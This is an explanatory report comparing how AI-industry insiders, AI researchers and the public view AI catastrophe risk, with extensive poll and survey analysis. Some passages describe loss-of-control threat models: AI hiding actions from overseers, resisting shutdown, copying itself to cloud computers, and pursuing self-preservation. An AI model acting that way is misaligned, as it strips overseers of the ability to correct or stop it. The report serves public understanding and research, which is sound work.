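# Why people in the AI industry and the wider public see AI risk differently, and how alarm spreads

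## The groups compared and four meanings of being worried about AI

People who build artificial intelligence, or who live and work among those who do, often say that human extinction could happen within years. Most of the wider public also tells pollsters it worries about AI, but AI has ranked low when people name the issues that matter most to them. The difference drew national attention in the United States in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) contrasts his accusation with the experience of most users, who find AI only modestly useful. The size of the gap, and on some questions its existence, depends on who counts as an insider and what "worried" means.

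### The labs and the circle around them

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, while OpenAI and Anthropic are near each other in San Francisco. The Real Deal's *Office leasing in San Francisco nears three decade peak* (2026) reports that OpenAI has spent three years leasing property in Mission Bay, that Anthropic has grown around its headquarters in South of Market, and that each passed a million square feet of offices in spring 2026.

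The San Francisco Bay Area is the leading example of a technology hub, a place where the AI industry concentrates. How concentrated the industry looks there depends on the measure. CBRE's *AI Boom Drives Office Leasing Surge in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the area has taken about 80 percent of the $578 billion in venture capital that AI companies have raised since 2019. The Next Web's *AI now wants half of America's tech office space*, using data from the property platform VTS, reports that South of Market and Mission Bay together account for a quarter of the office space AI firms are seeking nationwide. CBRE is a property firm and VTS sells software to landlords, so neither is a disinterested source. Jobs are less concentrated, and Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) found that the Bay Area had only 13 percent of US job postings related to AI. Work that involves AI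 has spread much further than the labs and their investors, and someone in Chicago or Atlanta can use AI all day without meeting a person who trains a frontier model.

A circle of safety researchers, funders and writers surrounds the labs. It includes nonprofits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Much of the money comes from donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, though the article is rather critical. Researchers in the circle often post their findings first on LessWrong, an online forum, and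 most of them live in the Bay Area or London, where they have friends, former colleagues and partners inside the labs. In this report, an insider is someone who works at a frontier lab or in this circle.

Insiders disagree about AI risk. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a picnic that Dony Christie, a community organizer in the AI safety scene, held in a San Francisco park in autumn 2026. He chose the park because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. The couple of dozen guests came from startups, large technology companies, research nonprofits and activist groups. One called safety an engineering problem. A protest organizer disagreed and wanted advanced AI development to stop completely, while a third guest would settle for heavy regulation and legal liability.

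### Experts who are not insiders

VandeHei and Allen illustrated the divide with a mid-career manager who uses AI to improve emails and an Anthropic data scientist who watches new models all day and talks about them all weekend. Their comparison leaves out AI researchers at large, the academics and engineers who work on machine learning outside the frontier labs and the AI safety community. These researchers know the technology far better than the manager does, but many do not share the data scientist's fears.

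Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or work experience in AI to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For the statement that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, the average rating was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. The exact sizes of these gaps are unreliable because only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, safety researchers made up about 9 percent of the respondents, and most of those came from a single fellowship program with which Field was also affiliated. "Industry" here means engineers and researchers in AI companies generally, so the figure is little evidence of what staff at OpenAI or Anthropic think. Still, the answers justify treating AI researchers at large and insiders as separate groups.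 A headline that "AI experts" fear extinction may be based on either group, and the comparison with the public will differ depending on which one it is.

The public is everyone else, including the many residents of San Francisco who have nothing to do with AI.

### What an AI catastrophe would be

An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control, caused by AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) grouped the routes to catastrophe that experts fear into two kinds. People could use very capable AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen, or they could lose control of the AI.

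Losing control is the less familiar idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose writing team included more than 100 independent experts, defines it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. For this to happen, a system would need certain abilities, such as hiding its actions from its overseers, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut it down. It would also need a tendency to use those abilities against human wishes, and people would have to put it where it could do damage, for example by giving it access to a power grid or to cloud computers on which it could copy itself.

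Such a tendency does not require malice. In one experiment that the report describes, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Training had produced a goal close to the intended one, and nobody could see the difference until the coin moved. The error was harmless in a game, but the fear is that a system capable enough to prevent people from correcting it could acquire a wrong goal in much the same way. People could also lose control without a struggle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively give up control as AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

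Experts disagree about whether any of this could end in extinction. Some find it plausible, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. The February 2026 safety report concluded, from evidence published before December 2025, that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control. By the autumn, Marketplace was listing OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, among the events that had brought the subject to national attention. The hack falls far short of a loss of control, but the report's conclusion is already old.

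The everyday harms of AI are distinct from an AI catastrophe. Criminals use AI for scams and blackmail, people use it to make sexual images of others without their consent, and some studies find that young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI are faring worse. These harms already have victims, and researchers can count at least some of them. Even very large job losses would not be a catastrophe in the sense used here, since people would survive and could still change course. Polls can blur this distinction, because someone who reports being worried about AI may be thinking of their pay or electricity bill. VandeHei and Allen observed that until September 2026, much of the American backlash was about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers.

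### Four measures of worry

The insiders' favorite measure is p(doom), a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios collected figures of 99.99 percent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and around 20 percent from Elon Musk. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gave 10 to 20 percent and said that any such number is a gut feeling. Some of these people mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization, and they often give no date.

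*Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay from the safety circle, raises another problem. A single number can combine separate questions: whether current methods can produce AI as capable as people across the board, whether such AI would quickly become superintelligent (far more capable than any human), and whether it would be hard to make a superintelligence do what people intend. Suppose one researcher puts the first two at 90 percent each and the chance of then failing to control the result at 12 percent, while a colleague puts the three at 20, 60 and 80 percent. Multiplying the estimates gives both a p(doom) of just under 10 percent, though the first researcher expects superintelligence and thinks people can probably manage it, while the second doubts that it will arrive but would expect disaster if it did.

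Pollsters more often measure concern, which is how worried people say they are when asked about a risk the pollster has chosen. Salience is how high an issue ranks when people name what matters most to them, so AI competes with rent, health care and every other issue.

Urgency is the belief that a danger is close enough to require action now. It depends heavily on a person's timeline, which is their forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability, and it tends to show in how they act. Matthew Khoriaty, one of the guests at the San Francisco picnic, turned down an Amazon job paying nearly $200,000 a year for a safety fellowship that paid a third as much. Elliot Callender, the protest organizer, told Marketplace that he now steps into crosswalks while cars are still coming, because the seconds saved seem worth more to him if he has few years left.

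Answers on one measure are a poor guide to answers on another. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of opinion research, stresses that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. It also found that the vast majority of survey questions about AI ask what people think. Pollsters therefore know a good deal about what the public believes, but much less about what people would give up because of those beliefs.

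Consider an invented respondent, a bus dispatcher in Ohio who answers four questions in one evening.

| Measure | Question | Her answer | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(doom) | How likely is AI to wipe out humanity by 2100? | 15 percent | High |
| Concern | How worried are you about that? | Very worried | High |
| Salience | What are the most important problems facing the country? | Prices, health care, immigration | Low |
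| Urgency | Does this danger call for action now? | No, that is a problem for her grandchildren's time | Low |

These answers are consistent. She believes the danger is real and finds it frightening, but thinks it is far away. If most people resembled her, newspapers could truthfully report either that the public shares the insiders' fear of extinction or that the public barely thinks about it. "The public is less worried" would be false for the first two rows and true for the others.

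Comparing p(doom) figures means little unless they have the same deadline. The dispatcher's 15 percent covers the years to 2100. Anthropic's head of alignment science (the work of making AI act as people intend) responded to Coxon by putting the chance that AI kills humanity in the next decade at over 10 percent. If the dispatcher spreads her risk evenly over the years to 2100, it comes to about 2 percent per decade, a fifth of his.

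### From a small circle to a public subject

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised the possibility that people might lose control of machines before there was an AI industry. The modern movement began around 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and began writing about AI that improves itself beyond human control. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else, including people. His book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014, and student groups were soon reading it. Most academics paid little attention. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently they wrote off the whole community as "very fringe".

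Safety research became a more organized field from the mid-2010s, as *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recounts. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a large part in this was played by the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned the philosophers' fears into five problems that engineers could work on, including systems that score well by exploiting a flaw in how people measure success. The early writings about these fears also helped create the industry they warned about. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* credits them with inspiring Sam Altman to found OpenAI. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to AI safety, until his exchange went bankrupt that year. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and extinction by AI became a regular news topic in 2023, when many prominent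 AI researchers signed open letters about the danger. Many insiders had been discussing it for a decade or more by then.

### Four explanations of the gap

More than one of the following four explanations could be right. The exposure explanation is that insiders are alarmed because they see AI's progress earlier and more fully than others do. VandeHei and Allen note that the labs work with new models weeks before release. The community explanation is that the alarm comes from who joins the insiders' circle and how its members influence one another. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues trace this process through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. The interest explanation is that talk of catastrophe persists because it benefits AI companies. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing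 Harms of AI* that such talk draws attention away from data centers and military AI, while Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that extinction is a story the industry itself created. The fourth explanation is that the public has sound reasons of its own for putting a distant and disputed danger below harms it can already see.

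## What the public says about AI catastrophe

In YouGov polls between April 2023 and April 2026, between 36 and 46 percent of Americans said they were concerned about AI ending the human race. About two months after the last of those polls, only 6 percent of registered voters named AI as one of their top two issues. These figures all predate 8 September 2026 and the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation. They are easy to misread because a pollster's small choices, such as whether to offer a middle answer, can change how concerned the public appears.

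### Concern about extinction since 2023

In a poll of 20,810 US adults on 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) first asked how concerned people were, "if at all", about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. The poll took place shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause in some AI development. YouGov asked a smaller sample the same question that November and has repeated it several times since.

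| Dates of interviews | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

MarketingProfs reported the lowest figure, from YouGov's survey of late 2024. YouGov (2025) found nearly the same level, 37 percent, in March 2025, before concern rebounded that June. Between two samples of about 1,100 people, a difference of less than about five points may be chance. The dip is slightly larger than that, but the two-point rise from November 2023 to the YouGov (2026) reading could be chance. AI improved greatly over these years, but the share of people who were concerned ended up about where it began.

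The other answers changed more. The share who were not very or not at all concerned fell from 47 percent in November 2023 to 38 percent in April 2026, while the share who were not sure rose from 11 to 18 percent. In net terms, most of the shift away from being unconcerned was to "not sure". Among people with an opinion, the concerned share rose from 48 to 54 percent, so the April 2026 results can be reported as showing a worried minority or a worried majority, depending on whether the unsure are counted. This problem is common in polling on AI. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that when Pew offers "not sure" on such questions, the share who choose it can reach the high teens or low 20s.

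Overall concern can also stay flat while groups move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in mid-September 2026, reported that 61 percent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 percent in 2023, while the share of conservatives had barely changed.

People are also much less likely to be very concerned about extinction than about some other AI risks. In the spring 2026 poll, 18 percent were very concerned about extinction, compared with 63 percent about deepfakes, 57 percent about a decline of human oversight in decision-making and 45 percent about the replacement of human jobs. The concern about oversight may be close to what many insiders fear, since an AI catastrophe includes a permanent loss of human control that leaves people alive. But respondents could equally have had in mind a bank that lets software refuse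 loans. Pollsters have asked about extinction much more often than about loss of control, so the public's view of loss of control is harder to know.

### Who answers the polls

YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel. The firm weights its samples by age, education, past vote and other traits so that they resemble the adult population. Weighting can correct for having too few retired people, but not for people who answer carelessly or as a joke.

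In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) left opt-in polls out of a comparison of American opinion because they can be unreliable. He cites one in which one in five American respondents under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. When Pew then put the question to a panel it had recruited at random, only 3 percent did.

An error of that size would make the YouGov series useless, but careless answers distort rare beliefs much more than common ones. Suppose a tenth of respondents answer at random, and half of those choose "concerned". The poll would then show 5 percent concerned about something nobody fears, and 45.5 percent concerned about something that 45 percent of careful respondents fear. A more serious worry is that people who join online panels may see technology differently from other people of the same age and voting history. That would bias the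 level of concern in every YouGov poll, though it would distort the trend less.

### Unease about AI in general

Pew has long asked a broader question about whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 37 percent were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 52 percent in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. Nearly all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18 to 9 percent over the five years.

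This series, which people often quote in arguments about catastrophe, measures how people feel about AI in daily life. In 2023, older adults were warier than younger adults of AI in daily life but less concerned about it ending humanity. Pew found that 61 percent of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 42 percent of adults under 30. When YouGov asked that April about AI ending humanity, 30 percent of the older group were concerned, compared with 60 percent of the younger group. Young adults have since become almost as wary of AI in daily life as people aged 65 and over, with 55 percent now more concerned than excited.

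Much of the general unease is about work. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70 percent expected fewer job opportunities, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79 percent expected AI to reduce jobs within ten years.

Roser compared five surveys of randomly chosen people to see whether the negative mood depended on the question. In all five, more Americans were negative than positive. The table below follows his comparison, except that the Annenberg figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), which describes an earlier survey than the one he used. The Ipsos figures, from an October poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, are the only ones collected after the autumn alarm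 began.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Choice | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 22 to 28 June | 3,488 | Concerned or excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | 4 to 11 May | 3,270 | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg | 17 February to 20 March | 1,330 | Negative or positive impact | 42% | 32% | 17% |
| Quinnipiac | 19 to 23 March | 1,397 | More harm or more good | 55% | – | 34% |
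| Ipsos | 9 to 13 October | 2,545 | Bad or good for society | 57% | – | 42% |

When people could choose a middle answer such as "both" or "equal", between 9 and 17 percent took the positive side, compared with 34 to 42 percent when they had to pick a side. The negative share varies much less. The questions differ in other ways too, so the middle answer may not explain the whole gap, but many people with a mildly favorable view of AI seem to choose it when they can. The common claim that only one American in eleven feels good about AI matches the responses to Pew's question but is misleading as a description of the country's views.

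### How the wording changes the answer

YouGov's poll of 3 April 2023 asked people about a pause in AI development, in words that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", before it asked about extinction. After critics pointed this out, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. It asked about the pause last and placed AI in a list of nine possible causes of extinction. It also did not ask the 10 percent who called extinction by AI impossible how concerned they were. Again, 46 percent were concerned, so the order of the questions had not produced the high figure.

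AI ranked fifth among the nine causes. About two-thirds of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity and a similar share about world war, while 53 percent were concerned about a pandemic and 52 percent about climate change. Below AI, 37 percent were concerned about an asteroid and 25 percent about an alien invasion. It is hard to believe that a quarter of Americans really fear aliens. People can easily say they are "somewhat concerned" about something terrible, partly because the question can mean either "how much does this worry you, given how likely you think it is?" or "how bad would it be?"

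Naming a cause seems to raise concern. Before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked the same people about the end of the human race in general, and 43 percent were concerned. That is lower than the figure for AI alone, even though the general question includes extinction by AI. YouGov connects this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than a vague one that includes it. A later YouGov survey, in February 2026, showed a similar pattern. Of 2,177 people, 41 percent were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, a few points lower than the share concerned about AI a month later.

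In the April 2023 poll, 44 percent called extinction by AI at least somewhat likely, almost the same share as said they were concerned about it. "Likely" should be the harder test, since a person can reasonably be concerned about a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Perhaps many respondents answered both questions to express unease. YouGov (2026) used a weaker word, "realistic", with people in Britain on 10 September. Someone who puts the danger at 5 percent could call it realistic, but would hardly call it likely.

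Verbal answers such as "likely" cannot be converted into a p(doom). Even if the 44 percent who answered "likely" in 2023 all meant better than even odds, and everyone else meant worse, the average probability could still lie anywhere from 22 to 72 percent. Asking for a number would remove this problem but create another, because a respondent who says 50 percent may mean even odds or "I have no idea".

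Concern about AI drops most when people have to compare it with other dangers. From 14 to 16 August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick from a list up to three causes that were "the most likely to cause human extinction". Fifty-five percent picked nuclear war, 34 percent climate change, 26 percent a pandemic and 22 percent a meteor or asteroid. Sixteen percent picked "Robots / artificial intelligence", one point more than volcanoes and tsunamis. Seven weeks earlier, 43 percent had told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race.

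These results can both be true because choosing from a list makes people rank dangers, so those who feel strongly about one are less likely to pick another. Democrats picked AI less often than Republicans did (12 percent to 18 percent), but they picked climate change far more often (56 percent to 12 percent). The following February, when YouGov asked about a technology ending humanity and didn't make people choose between causes, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans.

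Wording affects answers to some poll questions less than others. In April 2023 YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. The first had no arguments, the second quoted the open letter's fears, and the third added the critics' reply. Support for the pause was 57, 61 and 60 percent, respectively. Answers to questions about extinction vary far more. In two random-sample polls taken after the alarm began, Quinnipiac found 73 percent concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", while The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33 percent told Ipsos there was a high risk of human extinction.

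### Other countries

Most of this evidence is American, and Americans are unusually gloomy about AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries and finds that about as many people say products and services using AI make them excited as say they make them nervous, and many say both. It finds more excitement than nervousness in the Asia-Pacific region (64 percent excited, 52 percent nervous) and Latin America (56 and 47 percent), but less in Europe (39 and 50 percent). North America was the most negative region, with 29 percent excited and 65 percent nervous.

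Attitudes toward AI may have as much to do with language as with geography. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) groups the United States with Canada, Australia and Britain as countries that are more nervous and less excited than the rest. In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62 percent of Britons were nervous and 29 percent were excited, which is much closer to North American attitudes than to those elsewhere in Europe.

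Other global surveys also show that Americans' views of AI differ from those of the world as a whole. In a Gallup survey of 37 countries, optimism outweighed concern overall, though worry was high in Western countries (Diego-Rosell 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). However, a separate Pew survey, also of 37 countries, found pessimism about AI's effects on both jobs and inequality (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

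These surveys covered feelings, products and jobs, so they don't show whether people in Indonesia or Brazil think AI could end humanity. The differences between American generations show how poorly attitudes on those topics can predict belief in that risk. Dreksler and colleagues warned against generalizing from their review of opinion research. That caution applies especially to fear of extinction, because the long series of polls on it comes from one country.

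### Believing in the danger without ranking it

The best evidence on salience comes from a poll that asked the same people how likely AI was to cause human extinction and which issues mattered most to them. The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered US voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 for *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Twenty-seven percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and six percent listed AI among their top two issues. Twenty-five percent of all respondents said extinction was likely but did not list AI among their top two issues.

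By subtraction, about 2 percent of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two issues. That is roughly 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely, compared with between 5 and 6 percent of everyone else. These estimates are rough because of rounding, but expecting AI to wipe out humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter treated AI as a leading issue. About two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI highly did not think extinction was likely, and were presumably worried about jobs or some other harm.

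The gap between the public and the industry is one of salience, because voters who thought an AI catastrophe likely did not rank AI much higher than other voters did. These voters, a quarter of the American electorate, still named two other issues first, even though their answer was more pessimistic than that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose estimate of 10 to 25 percent would not count as "likely" in ordinary speech.

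The magazine's title goes too far in saying "don't care." Voters could choose only two issues, so someone who ranked AI third would look the same as someone who never thought about it. Others may believe that nothing can stop a catastrophe, or that it is centuries away. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 51 percent thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years, from any cause, but only 18 percent thought so when asked about the next ten years.

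Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. YouGov's spring 2026 poll fits this account. Sixty-one percent expected AI to affect society a lot, while 19 percent expected it to affect their own lives a lot.

Many people who answer "likely" may never have considered the question before and may not think about it again. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, said opinion on AI was still forming and that nothing about it was stable. A quarter of Americans, after all, told YouGov in 2023 that an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. A single poll question cannot distinguish a settled belief from a casual answer. Asking the same people again some months later would help, as would asking what they would give up to reduce the risk.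 If the belief is shallow, the 27 percent overstates how far the public agrees with the insiders, though the 6 percent would still fairly measure how little AI mattered to voters that spring.

The public may not always treat AI as a low priority. Jain compared it to abortion. Overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular even before the Supreme Court did so, but he said polls had not shown how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. Yank-Jacobs worried that a crisis would make AI a leading issue in the same way.

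## What AI researchers and lab staff say

AI experts as a whole are more hopeful about AI than the public is. When Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 how likely an AI catastrophe was, the median answer was 5 percent. A smaller group, made up of safety researchers and some frontier lab staff, is the most alarmed. It is unclear how many lab staff belong to this group, because surveys have reached thousands of people who write AI papers but few who train frontier models.

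### Hopeful experts and a wary public

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Seventy-six percent of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. Fifteen percent of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 51 percent of the public were.

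Pew found its experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences from 2023 and 2024 and emailing those who lived in the United States. Some of the conferences dealt with business, policy or ethics, so some of the experts may study AI's effects on society and never have trained a model. Pew could not weight the answers because no reliable count of the AI profession exists. The lack of weighting matters because 63 percent of the men who replied expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with only 36 percent of the women. The overall figure of 56 percent implies that about three-quarters of the respondents were men. An even split would have given about 50 percent, still roughly three times the public's figure.

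The experts were hopeful even though they expected AI to change a good deal. They were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62 percent to 33 percent), though less likely to expect fewer jobs overall. They trusted the companies only slightly more than the public did. Fifty-five percent of experts and 59 percent of the public had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Majorities of both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. University experts trusted companies less than experts in private firms did.

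The 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly report on the state of the field, again used Pew's figures to show how far experts and the public disagree. Futurism's *Ordinary People Fear AI*, an article about the Stanford report, cited the finding that 84 percent of experts but 44 percent of US adults expected AI to be good for medical care. For the economy, the figures were 69 and 21 percent. By then the answers were more than a year old. Futurism called the optimists "giddy industry insiders", and the summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with Pew's Eileen Yam similarly refers to the optimism of "AI insiders". Both descriptions are misleading, because Pew's sample included many academics and Pew did not single out staff of frontier labs.

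Pew's main findings don't cover extinction. Someone can expect AI to benefit the country over the next 20 years and still put the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten, so these findings don't show how many experts fear a catastrophe.

### Why 5 percent and 16 percent are both right

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at major AI conferences or in journals, and asked about extinction in several ways. One version, which set no deadline, asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 1,321 researchers answered this version. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent.

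The two averages differ because a minority gave very high numbers. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 3, 5, 5, 15, 20, 40 and 70 percent, the median (the midpoint of the ranked answers) would be 5 percent and the mean would be 16 percent. Without the 70 percent answer, the mean would fall to 10 percent and the median would stay at 5. Four of the ten answers are above 10 percent, about the same share that Field gives for the real survey.

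A newspaper could therefore truthfully print either average. The median is the better guide to the typical researcher. The mean is more useful for giving every researcher's estimate equal weight, though it depends heavily on a few people whose numbers may be rough guesses. The gap between the two shows that the researchers disagreed widely, with many thinking a catastrophe very unlikely and others thinking it a serious possibility.

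Survey results can depend even more on who answers than on which average is used. In March 2026 Kestin and Soares put a similar question to people at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Among the 89 people who completed both of their surveys, the median estimate before the talk was between 40 and 60 percent. Estimates may have been higher partly because Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and because AI had improved since 2023. But people who attend a talk with that title are also likely to be unusually worried. Who chooses to respond could skew any voluntary survey about AI risk in either direction, though less severely.

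O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to the 2023 survey on other grounds. They argue that asking researchers for a probability assumes they have privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They also point out that the organization behind the survey focuses on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The first objection is a good reason not to treat the 5 percent figure as a measurement of the danger, but a weaker reason to ignore the answers, which still show how much researchers disagreed.

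### When researchers name their own worries

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed people who had published AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses from 92 countries. The survey was published in March 2026, but respondents answered it in June and July 2024, slightly before Pew's experts answered theirs. About 8 percent of the people invited replied, and 77 percent of those in the final sample worked at universities or research organizations.

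These researchers were hopeful too. Eighty-seven percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 government survey of the British public, 57 percent held the first view and 28 percent the second. The comparison is loose because one sample was global and the other national, but the gap is in the same direction as in Pew's comparison.

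The study asked about harms in two ways. When researchers picked from a list, their top three were disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime, the same three that the British public had chosen. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers into categories.

| Category of worry | Share of answers |
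|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

Privacy was a much less prominent worry when people had to name one themselves than when they were given a list. A list reminds people of harms they agree are bad, but without one they name whatever is already on their minds. More researchers volunteered hype than extinction as their greatest worry.

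O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that only 3 percent of researchers prioritize existential risk. That figure may understate the fear this report covers, because they counted worries about controlling AI, and about humans losing their agency to it, as separate categories. Adding those two to existential risk gives up to 8.4 percent, or less if some answers fell into more than one category. The combined fear would then rank just behind misinformation and ahead of jobs. Merging malicious use with misuse would create a category of as much as 20 percent, so the ranking depends partly on how the coders grouped the answers. Under any reasonable grouping, though, most researchers were more worried about something else.

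This result is compatible with the 2023 one. A researcher who gives catastrophe a 15 percent chance may still worry most about misinformation, perhaps because it is already happening.

The researchers' worries varied with their expectations about the technology. Half agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most mental work, was inevitable. Of these, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more likely to worry about hype. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of a professional association for AI researchers, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher with that view has little reason to fear that superintelligence will arrive soon. AI has advanced a great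 deal since then and some researchers may have changed their minds, but the answers have not been collected again.

### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Field's survey of 111 experts helps explain why people with similar training disagree. The answers tended to fall into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that might be hard to control. They expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

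The clusters overlap. Seventy-seven percent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least about a fifth agreed with both statements. Someone could reasonably agree with both if they think the danger deserves research but find the public warnings excessive.

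Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Twenty-one percent knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Another was scalable oversight, which covers ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

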